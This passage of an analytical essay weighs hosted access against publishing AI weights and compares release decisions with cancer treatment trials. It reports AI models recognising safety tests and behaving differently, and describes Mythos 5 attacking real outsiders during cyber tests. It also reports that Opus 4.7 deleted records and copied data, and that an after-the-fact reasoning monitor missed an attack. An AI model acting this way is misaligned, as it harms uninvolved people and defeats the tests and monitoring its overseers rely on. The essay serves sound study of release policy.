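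Commey's baseline has defenders working slightly faster (μ = 2.5), which raises the chance to 60% for six months and 42% for three.

A short head start fails mostly because defenders run out of time. Each extra month helps less, because attackers are searching too, and with μ = 2 even an unlimited head start would work only 68% of the time. Speeding up defenders can help more. With a six-month head start, doubling their speed raises the chance of success from 52% to 74%, while extending the head start to a year raises it only to 64%. In Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, repairing flaws became slower than finding them, so paying for more repairs might have achieved more than extra months of early access.

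A long head start can do little good if defenders are slow and attackers are fast. In another of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average and attackers take three months, and a one-year head start works 11% of the time.

The formula covers one typical deployment, so a 52% chance of success doesn't mean that 52% of all vulnerable organisations are safe. A bank with early access may protect itself while a hospital without access remains exposed. The formula also leaves out faulty repairs and possible leaks of the model by selected organisations, both of which would lower the chance of success.

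### A simulated race to repair software

Landolt and colleagues also favour giving defenders a head start. They simulate an attacker and a defender competing over a few software flaws in week-long rounds. The attacker has to find a flaw and write code that exploits it, while the defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, test it and send it to users, who then take about nine weeks to install it.

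Because the defender has more steps, giving both sides the same model can leave the attacker ahead. Landolt and colleagues estimate that an attacker using Mythos Preview has a 31% weekly chance of finding a flaw and a 26% weekly chance of writing the exploit, so the two steps take about seven weeks on average. The defender is more likely to succeed at some steps but needs about ten weeks to send out a repair.

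If the attacker has only the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the two steps take nearly 12 weeks. The defender can then usually send out the repair first, though many users won't have installed it yet.

In the main simulation, with two flaws, the best head start lasts 24 weeks. It reduces the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with immediate public release. Withholding the model from everyone does worse than the head start, because the defender then has only the older model too.

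Landolt and colleagues then tried 150 variations of the success rates for each of four steps between successive models, from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview. A head start was best in 80% to 95% of the variations, depending on the step, and most often for the step to Mythos Preview.

That range understates the uncertainty. The success rates came from the language model GPT-5.1 playing five invented experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer. All five read the same evidence and probably share many of the same errors. If GPT-5.1 misjudged how easily a model writes exploits, all five estimates could be wrong in the same direction, and the range would not reflect that error because the draws varied the rates only as far as the five disagreed.

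Nobody has measured how much is lost with each week of delay either. Landolt and colleagues chose a value for this loss from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum length. For the step to Mythos Preview, some head start was still best at the other values they examined, but the best length changed.

The simulation also covers only one generation of models, with no competing developers. The attacker uses the older model until the head start ends and can't steal the new one or find a substitute. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated attackers would have found a substitute within 24 weeks about 35% of the time. Adding that possibility would make a head start less valuable and probably shorten the optimal head start.

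The simulation lets the defender see exactly how far the attacker has got, which is unrealistically helpful, but it also assumes the attacker ignores the cost of attacking, so it may overstate the number of attacks. It gives a plausible reason to let defenders go first, but its figures of 24 weeks and 80% to 95% depend too heavily on unmeasured inputs to guide a real release.

### How much time do developers have?

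*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models lag by checking when closed models reached similar benchmark scores. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. An earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI, using its own index, put the average gap since January 2026 at four months.

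The gap in cybersecurity looks longer. Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The cybersecurity gap matters more to a developer worried about hacking, because a model can do well on general tests and still be poor at breaking into networks.

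These gaps suggest that Commey's average of 13 months for attackers may be too high. Assuming defenders take six months on average, a six-month head start would work about 52% of the time with Commey's figure, about 44% if attackers averaged six and a half months, and about 32% if they averaged three.

But benchmark gaps don't directly measure how long attackers must wait. Commey points out that matching a score, obtaining a usable substitute and carrying out an attack are separate steps. Sophisticated attackers might steal a model well before an open one catches up. And if competitors catch up partly by training on a hosted model's answers, keeping that model private could lengthen the gap.

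An open-weight release also reaches everyone on the same day, whereas Commey assumes that attackers and defenders find substitutes independently. If both were waiting for the same release, any advantage would go to whichever could use it sooner. For an earlier model, Kimi K3, Moonshot recommended a system with at least 64 specialised chips, which a state agency could afford more easily than a small hospital.

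The shared release date can help defenders plan. If attackers had no other route and the release was certain to come in exactly six months, defenders who take six months on average would have a 63% chance of finishing in time. With three months' notice, the chance would be 39%.

In practice, the notice may be much shorter. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot began offering the model through its own servers on October 23 and promised to publish the weights by November 4. The model scored 55 on one overall index, close to the leading closed model's 58. Another developer planning a six-month trial of a similar model would have had 12 days' warning that a substitute's weights would be public.

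A weaker substitute can still be useful to an attacker. Commey cites AISI's estimates that an attempt at a long simulated cyberattack costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, at advertised prices. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude.

Defenders can also shorten their own head start by publishing a repair. Attackers can compare the old and new code to locate the flaw, then attack users who haven't installed the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 took Firefox security fixes that were public but hadn't yet reached users and turned them into working exploits for six releases. Defenders therefore have to count the time until users install a repair, as Landolt and colleagues do.

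In June 2026, Uren argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open models had made the debate about restricting Mythos Preview irrelevant. That goes too far if open models are still six months behind in cybersecurity, because many organisations can repair important software in that time. But a restriction that lasts much longer will increasingly affect defenders and opportunistic attackers, while the most capable attackers use other tools.

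### Anthropic's six-week delay

Developers can also delay before they start training a model. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as intended) and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

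Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, losing the full six weeks would erase about half its lead.

The six-week delay to pretraining may postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which these capabilities arrive a median of only two to three days later. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is probably small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so it can start pretraining with better methods than it had in November.

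If that estimate is about right, Anthropic gave up less than six weeks of its lead, but the rest of the world also gained very little time to prepare. The delay could still be worthwhile if Anthropic uses it well, for example to improve security. That would make the weights harder to steal and so slow one way sophisticated attackers could get a substitute. An estimate of when capabilities arrive doesn't measure that benefit.

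Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into making future models more capable. The aim is to slow a feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. Amodei proposed that legislation start with a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Because a waiting period applies to every new model, its effects can add up. Lifland gives these median delays if developers kept to the rule throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development:

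| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The forecasts behind these medians are very uncertain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model for a later milestone, superintelligence. They estimated that the 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

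Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow to 85 when it should stop the car.

Amodei rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Lifland wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would allow. If he is right, no developer can gain enough time by waiting on its own. But if the safety work needs only a few months, as in some of Bostrom's scenarios, a leading company might finish it before its rivals catch up.

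## Where does the comparison between surgery and AI release break down?

The comparison breaks down mainly because some AI models behave differently when they detect a test, which tumours cannot do, and because a published model can harm people who never agreed to the risk. Developers also have far fewer releases to learn from than doctors have patients, and the model people download may behave differently from the one the developer tested. The trial itself can also do lasting damage, although this is true of cancer drugs too.

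### Tests that a model can recognise

A tumour shrinks or grows in the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. If it behaves well only during tests, the trial loses much of its value.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network. The model went outside the exercise and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI then investigated how common such behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises in which eight models had the chance to attack an outsider. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs. The rate was much lower for newer Claude models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus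 5.5.

That looks like a large improvement, but the newer models also wrote much more often in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test, though Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the fall comes from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests. The problem also affects models with public weights. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost never recognising tests to nearly matching American ones within a few months.

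Cancer medicine has a milder version of this problem in drug-resistant cells. Suppose a tumour contains a billion cells, and one in a million resists a drug. If the drug kills all the others, 1,000 cells remain, far too few for a scan to detect. After twenty doublings there are a billion again, all resistant. The early scan was misleadingly good, but the cells weren't responding to it. They had a chance mutation and would have survived even if nobody had scanned the patient.

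Selection like this can happen in AI without any strategy on the model's part. If a developer keeps retraining a model until it passes a fixed set of tests, the retraining removes the faults those tests detect and leaves the rest. One fault that could survive is a tendency to behave well only in situations that resemble a test. Repeated scans will eventually show a tumour that has regrown, but repeating the same tests may never reveal this fault.

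But recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar situations in real use, such as meeting a warning or a restriction partway through a long task. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was for. In a separate experiment, telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed its success rate substantially, and correct and false descriptions moved the rate in opposite directions.

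An informal experiment on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fits that result. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a task with a tempting shortcut, and it cheated in 34% of attempts. The rate fell to 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour, perhaps because the line hints at what the test measures. The same line barely affected the older Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. But peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

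The direction of the error therefore depends on how the model interprets its situation:

| How the model interprets the situation | Likely effect on its behaviour | Likely error in the result |
|---|---|---|
| The targets are simulated, so nothing real is at stake | More harmful actions | The test overstates the danger |
| Someone is checking its alignment | Fewer harmful actions | The test understates the danger |
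| The test measures something else, such as persistence | Could go either way | Unknown |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's exercises. But in 89% of its runs, its output stated that its tool results were fabricated, so the 32% figure may overestimate how often it would do this in a real network.

Developers have started to measure how often a model's awareness of a test shapes its choices. Anthropic looks for such cases with tools that read a model's internal activity, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, outsiders don't know which way to correct the results.

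Hosted access avoids part of the problem, because customers' requests are real use rather than tests. Anthropic spent 24 hours reviewing Mythos Preview's alignment before letting it work more widely as an agent inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, in monitored internal use, and argues that developers should rely more on staged deployment. Staged deployment requires developers to notice bad behaviour when it happens. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

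A trial that some models recognise as a test can still be worth running, but it justifies a shorter delay. In the earlier invented example, suppose a third of the harmful models that the trial would otherwise have caught recognised it and behaved well as a result. The longest worthwhile delay would then fall from about 15 months to about nine.

### Damage that outlasts the trial

Doctors can stop giving an immunotherapy drug at any time, but its side effects may be permanent. A checkpoint inhibitor, for example, may leave a patient needing thyroid hormone replacement for life, even if surgery alone would have cured her.

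AI trials have also had effects that nobody could fully reverse. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error gave them access. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It deleted records and copied user data in bulk, and ending the test did not erase the copies.

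UK AISI's own tests also affected outsiders. Mythos 5 took actions that reached real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

These incidents don't show that ordinary hosted access is equally risky. The testers had switched off the safeguards that protect the public versions, as they usually do when measuring hacking skills. Anthropic found that the cyber safeguards on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. It also thinks none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been cut off from the internet as intended. A closer medical parallel may be a hospital that gives the wrong dose, which is more a reason to improve the hospital's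 procedures than to abandon the drug.

However, Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious, and the company was slow to find out what had happened. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, long enough for someone to step in. One incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. The company found it only after discovering more transcripts in August. It then searched about 481 million and found no other case as severe.

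Automated monitoring might not have helped. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning after the event, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. But a separate monitor that can block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

A developer therefore has to ask whether it can contain a trial's effects as well as stop the model. A hosted trial still has an advantage over publication, because the developer can end access and fix its monitoring after an incident.

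### The model on trial and the model people download

A developer that hosts an AI model adds standing instructions, filters that block dangerous requests, checks on who is using the service and a way to ban people. Someone who downloads the weights gets none of these unless they rebuild them, and can also fine-tune the model to behave differently.

The better the hosted safeguards work, the less a developer can learn about the weights from a hosted period without serious incidents. Suppose that Anthropic had tried Mythos 5 only with the cyber safeguards from Fable 5. According to the company's analysis, those safeguards would have blocked the attacks, so the trial might have ended without a serious incident even though the weights were just as capable of the attacks.

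Doctors face a related gap between the tumour they can measure and the deposits they can't, which may be why docetaxel cleared more breast tumours in B-27 without significantly improving survival. Still, the breast tumour is a better guide to hidden spread than a model's hosted use is to its behaviour once the weights are published. The metastases grew from the same cancer, the same drug reaches them, and nobody alters them on purpose to make the treatment fail, as people can with published weights. A complete response also predicts a patient's survival well, but nobody has measured how well good behaviour under hosted access predicts the harm a model does after publication.

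Developers can try to narrow the gap by building protection into the weights, for example by removing dangerous material from the data before training so that the model never learns it. UK AISI assessed this method in October 2026 on open-weight models of proteins. The method worked and was selective in what it removed, but AISI warned that fine-tuning might undo it. A user could retrain the model on the missing material.

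A developer can also imitate what users will do, as OpenAI did when its staff fine-tuned gpt-oss before publishing it. That brings the tested model closer to the released one, but the staff can only try the changes they think of. Some users will also weaken the safeguards by accident. For example, a company may retrain a model on its customer-service records without checking whether the model still refuses dangerous requests.

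Misuse during hosted access is therefore more reliable evidence about a model's risk than the absence of misuse. If people can misuse a model despite the safeguards, they will almost certainly be able to misuse it without them. An absence of misuse could be due to the model, the safeguards or criminals using something else. In cancer, by contrast, both good and bad responses to treatment are informative about a patient's outlook.

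A developer can still learn things from hosted access that remain true after publication. They can discover an unexpected ability or a common mistake in medical answers, and see what people want to use the model for.

### Thousands of patients, but one release

The breast cancer sequencing trials randomised thousands of women, but each major AI release happens only once and has no matching release for comparison. If a developer publishes a model after a hosted trial and little goes wrong, little might have gone wrong without the trial.

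A randomized trial of hosted access would need far more releases than developers are likely to make. In the earlier invented example, developers released a harmful model in 8% of decisions when they published at once and in 2% when they tested first. To have an 80% chance of detecting even a difference this large, researchers would have to randomly assign about 200 releases to each policy. The releases would also need to be similar enough to compare, and developers would have to accept random assignment.

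Within one hosted release, though, a developer can randomly assign users to the new or old version, so a difference between the two groups is probably due to the model. OpenAI made a similar comparison in a small trial of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, but judged the update largely by whether users liked it.

Randomisation would have been more useful with a better outcome measure, such as whether users later regretted acting on the model's advice. It works less well for harm to people other than the user. If someone uses the new version to defraud a pensioner who has never used a chatbot, the victim is in neither group. If the victim uses the old version, the fraud could be counted against that version. A developer also can't run a randomised comparison on published weights, because anyone in the control group can download them.

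Developers can also learn by comparing successive versions, but the evidence is harder to interpret. In AISI's exercises, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic ran its own simulated version of a Mythos 5 incident and found a much smaller fall, from roughly 80% to roughly 30%. The two organisations used different exercises and counted different actions, so the rates needn't match. But a developer that saw only one of these results could reach a very different estimate of how much safer the new model was than if it had seen only the other.

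New versions of an AI model also differ from old ones in many ways at once, the same problem that weakened MD Anderson's comparison with earlier patients. One difference between AI versions is how often they recognise that they are being tested.

Unlike doctors, who can't rerun a patient's treatment from the same starting point, developers can return a model to the same situation as often as they like and change one detail each time. Järviniemi and colleagues did this with Mythos 5. During long tasks, software condenses a model's earlier work into a summary, from which the model continues. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added statements that the software maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise, and let the model continue with simulated tools.

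After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it still attacked in every run, even with 16 additions. When the summary also contained a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in three of 25 runs. Lack of information therefore can't fully explain the attacks. Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where, if asked, they answered that attacking would cause harm.

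Reruns can also show that a good outcome was lucky. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an internal research model stopped its attack as soon as it concluded that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack.

Rare behaviour takes many runs to find. If a model attacks in 0.3% of runs, as Mythos 5.1 did in AISI's exercises, a set of 43 runs has only a 12% chance of including an attack. A developer would need about 1,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one.

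Developers can learn more about how one model behaves than doctors can learn about one patient. They know much less about whether a hosted trial makes releases safer, because the evidence for that depends on the number of releases, and a thousand runs of one model count as only one release.

### Who agreed to the risk?

A woman who has chemotherapy before surgery agrees to it, can stop it, and is the one who benefits if it works, so she may reasonably accept a serious risk for a better chance of cure. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the developer makes the decision, users get most of the direct benefit, and people who have never heard of the model may be harmed. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 targeted had not agreed to take part in a test. Bostrom's comparison of launching superintelligence to heart surgery has the same problem, on a much larger scale.

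A patient who weighs a 92% chance of benefit against an 8% chance of harm will experience either outcome herself. In the hypothetical release, 100 units of benefit might go to a million users, while 900 units of damage fall on a few thousand fraud victims. The expected value can favour publication even though the victims gain nothing and had no chance to refuse.

Individual consent can't be the right standard for every release, because nobody could ask everyone affected, and a single refusal would block any model. Medicine doesn't always apply that standard either. An antibiotic benefits the patient who takes it, but it also helps resistant bacteria spread to people who never took it. Societies handle this with prescription rules and public health agencies, which can weigh the interests of people other than the patient.

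Drug regulation may therefore be a better guide to publication than a patient's decision. A regulator can require evidence from the manufacturer, which has a financial interest in approval, and decide on behalf of people who can't judge the evidence themselves. Consent is still practical for some parts of an AI trial. A developer can ask volunteers to try a hosted model and can keep hacking tests off the systems of people who haven't agreed to take part.

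### Surgery is often necessary, but publication is optional

Most of the women in the breast cancer trials needed an operation, often even when doctors could no longer find the tumour on examination. Nearly everyone expected to have surgery, and the chemotherapy was preparation for it.

A developer can offer hosted access for years and never publish the weights. This is closer to "watch and wait" for rectal cancer, where the operation may never happen, than to treatment given before a planned operation. A developer therefore needs a reason to publish the weights beyond having completed a hosted trial.

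There are good arguments for releasing a model's weights, and one of the best is that outsiders can check the model for themselves. METR has wide access to transcripts and staff for its investigation of Anthropic's four incidents, but its agreement with the company lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides consent. Anyone with the weights could rerun a model, study its internal activity and publish the results without asking permission. Outsiders could also measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, which cheema wants Anthropic to report. They couldn't learn everything from the weights, since Järviniemi and colleagues also lacked information about how the developers had trained their models.

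People who run a model themselves also have more control over it. A hospital can keep patients' records on its own machines, and a business can go on using a version that works. Commey points out that hosted access may expose customers' requests to the provider, and that one failure there can affect all customers at once. An organisation with its own copy of the weights could keep working through a recall like that of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026.

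Open weights can also increase competition. If a few companies control the best models, they can decide who gets access and at what price. Smaller companies can build on published weights without depending on a rival. Commey counts competition, privacy and resilience among the benefits of openness, and notes that restricting access could also cause losses, for instance if someone breaches the provider or gains political control over it.

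The main argument against publication is that the same freedom enables misuse. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that open-weight AI increases the risk that malicious actors will develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out large cyberattacks. Commey cites earlier work by Kapoor and colleagues, who attribute both the benefits and the harms of open models to users' ability to adapt them and developers' limited ability to monitor them. The features a hospital needs to keep its records private can also help a criminal avoid being caught.

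Some of the benefits don't require full publication. A developer could give independent auditors secure access to the weights, which would allow much of the outside checking. It could also sign long contracts to keep a version available. Neither would help much if a small company can't afford the hosted price or an organisation can't send its data outside. A smaller open model may be enough for them. If a close substitute already exists, publishing another model adds less benefit as well as less risk.
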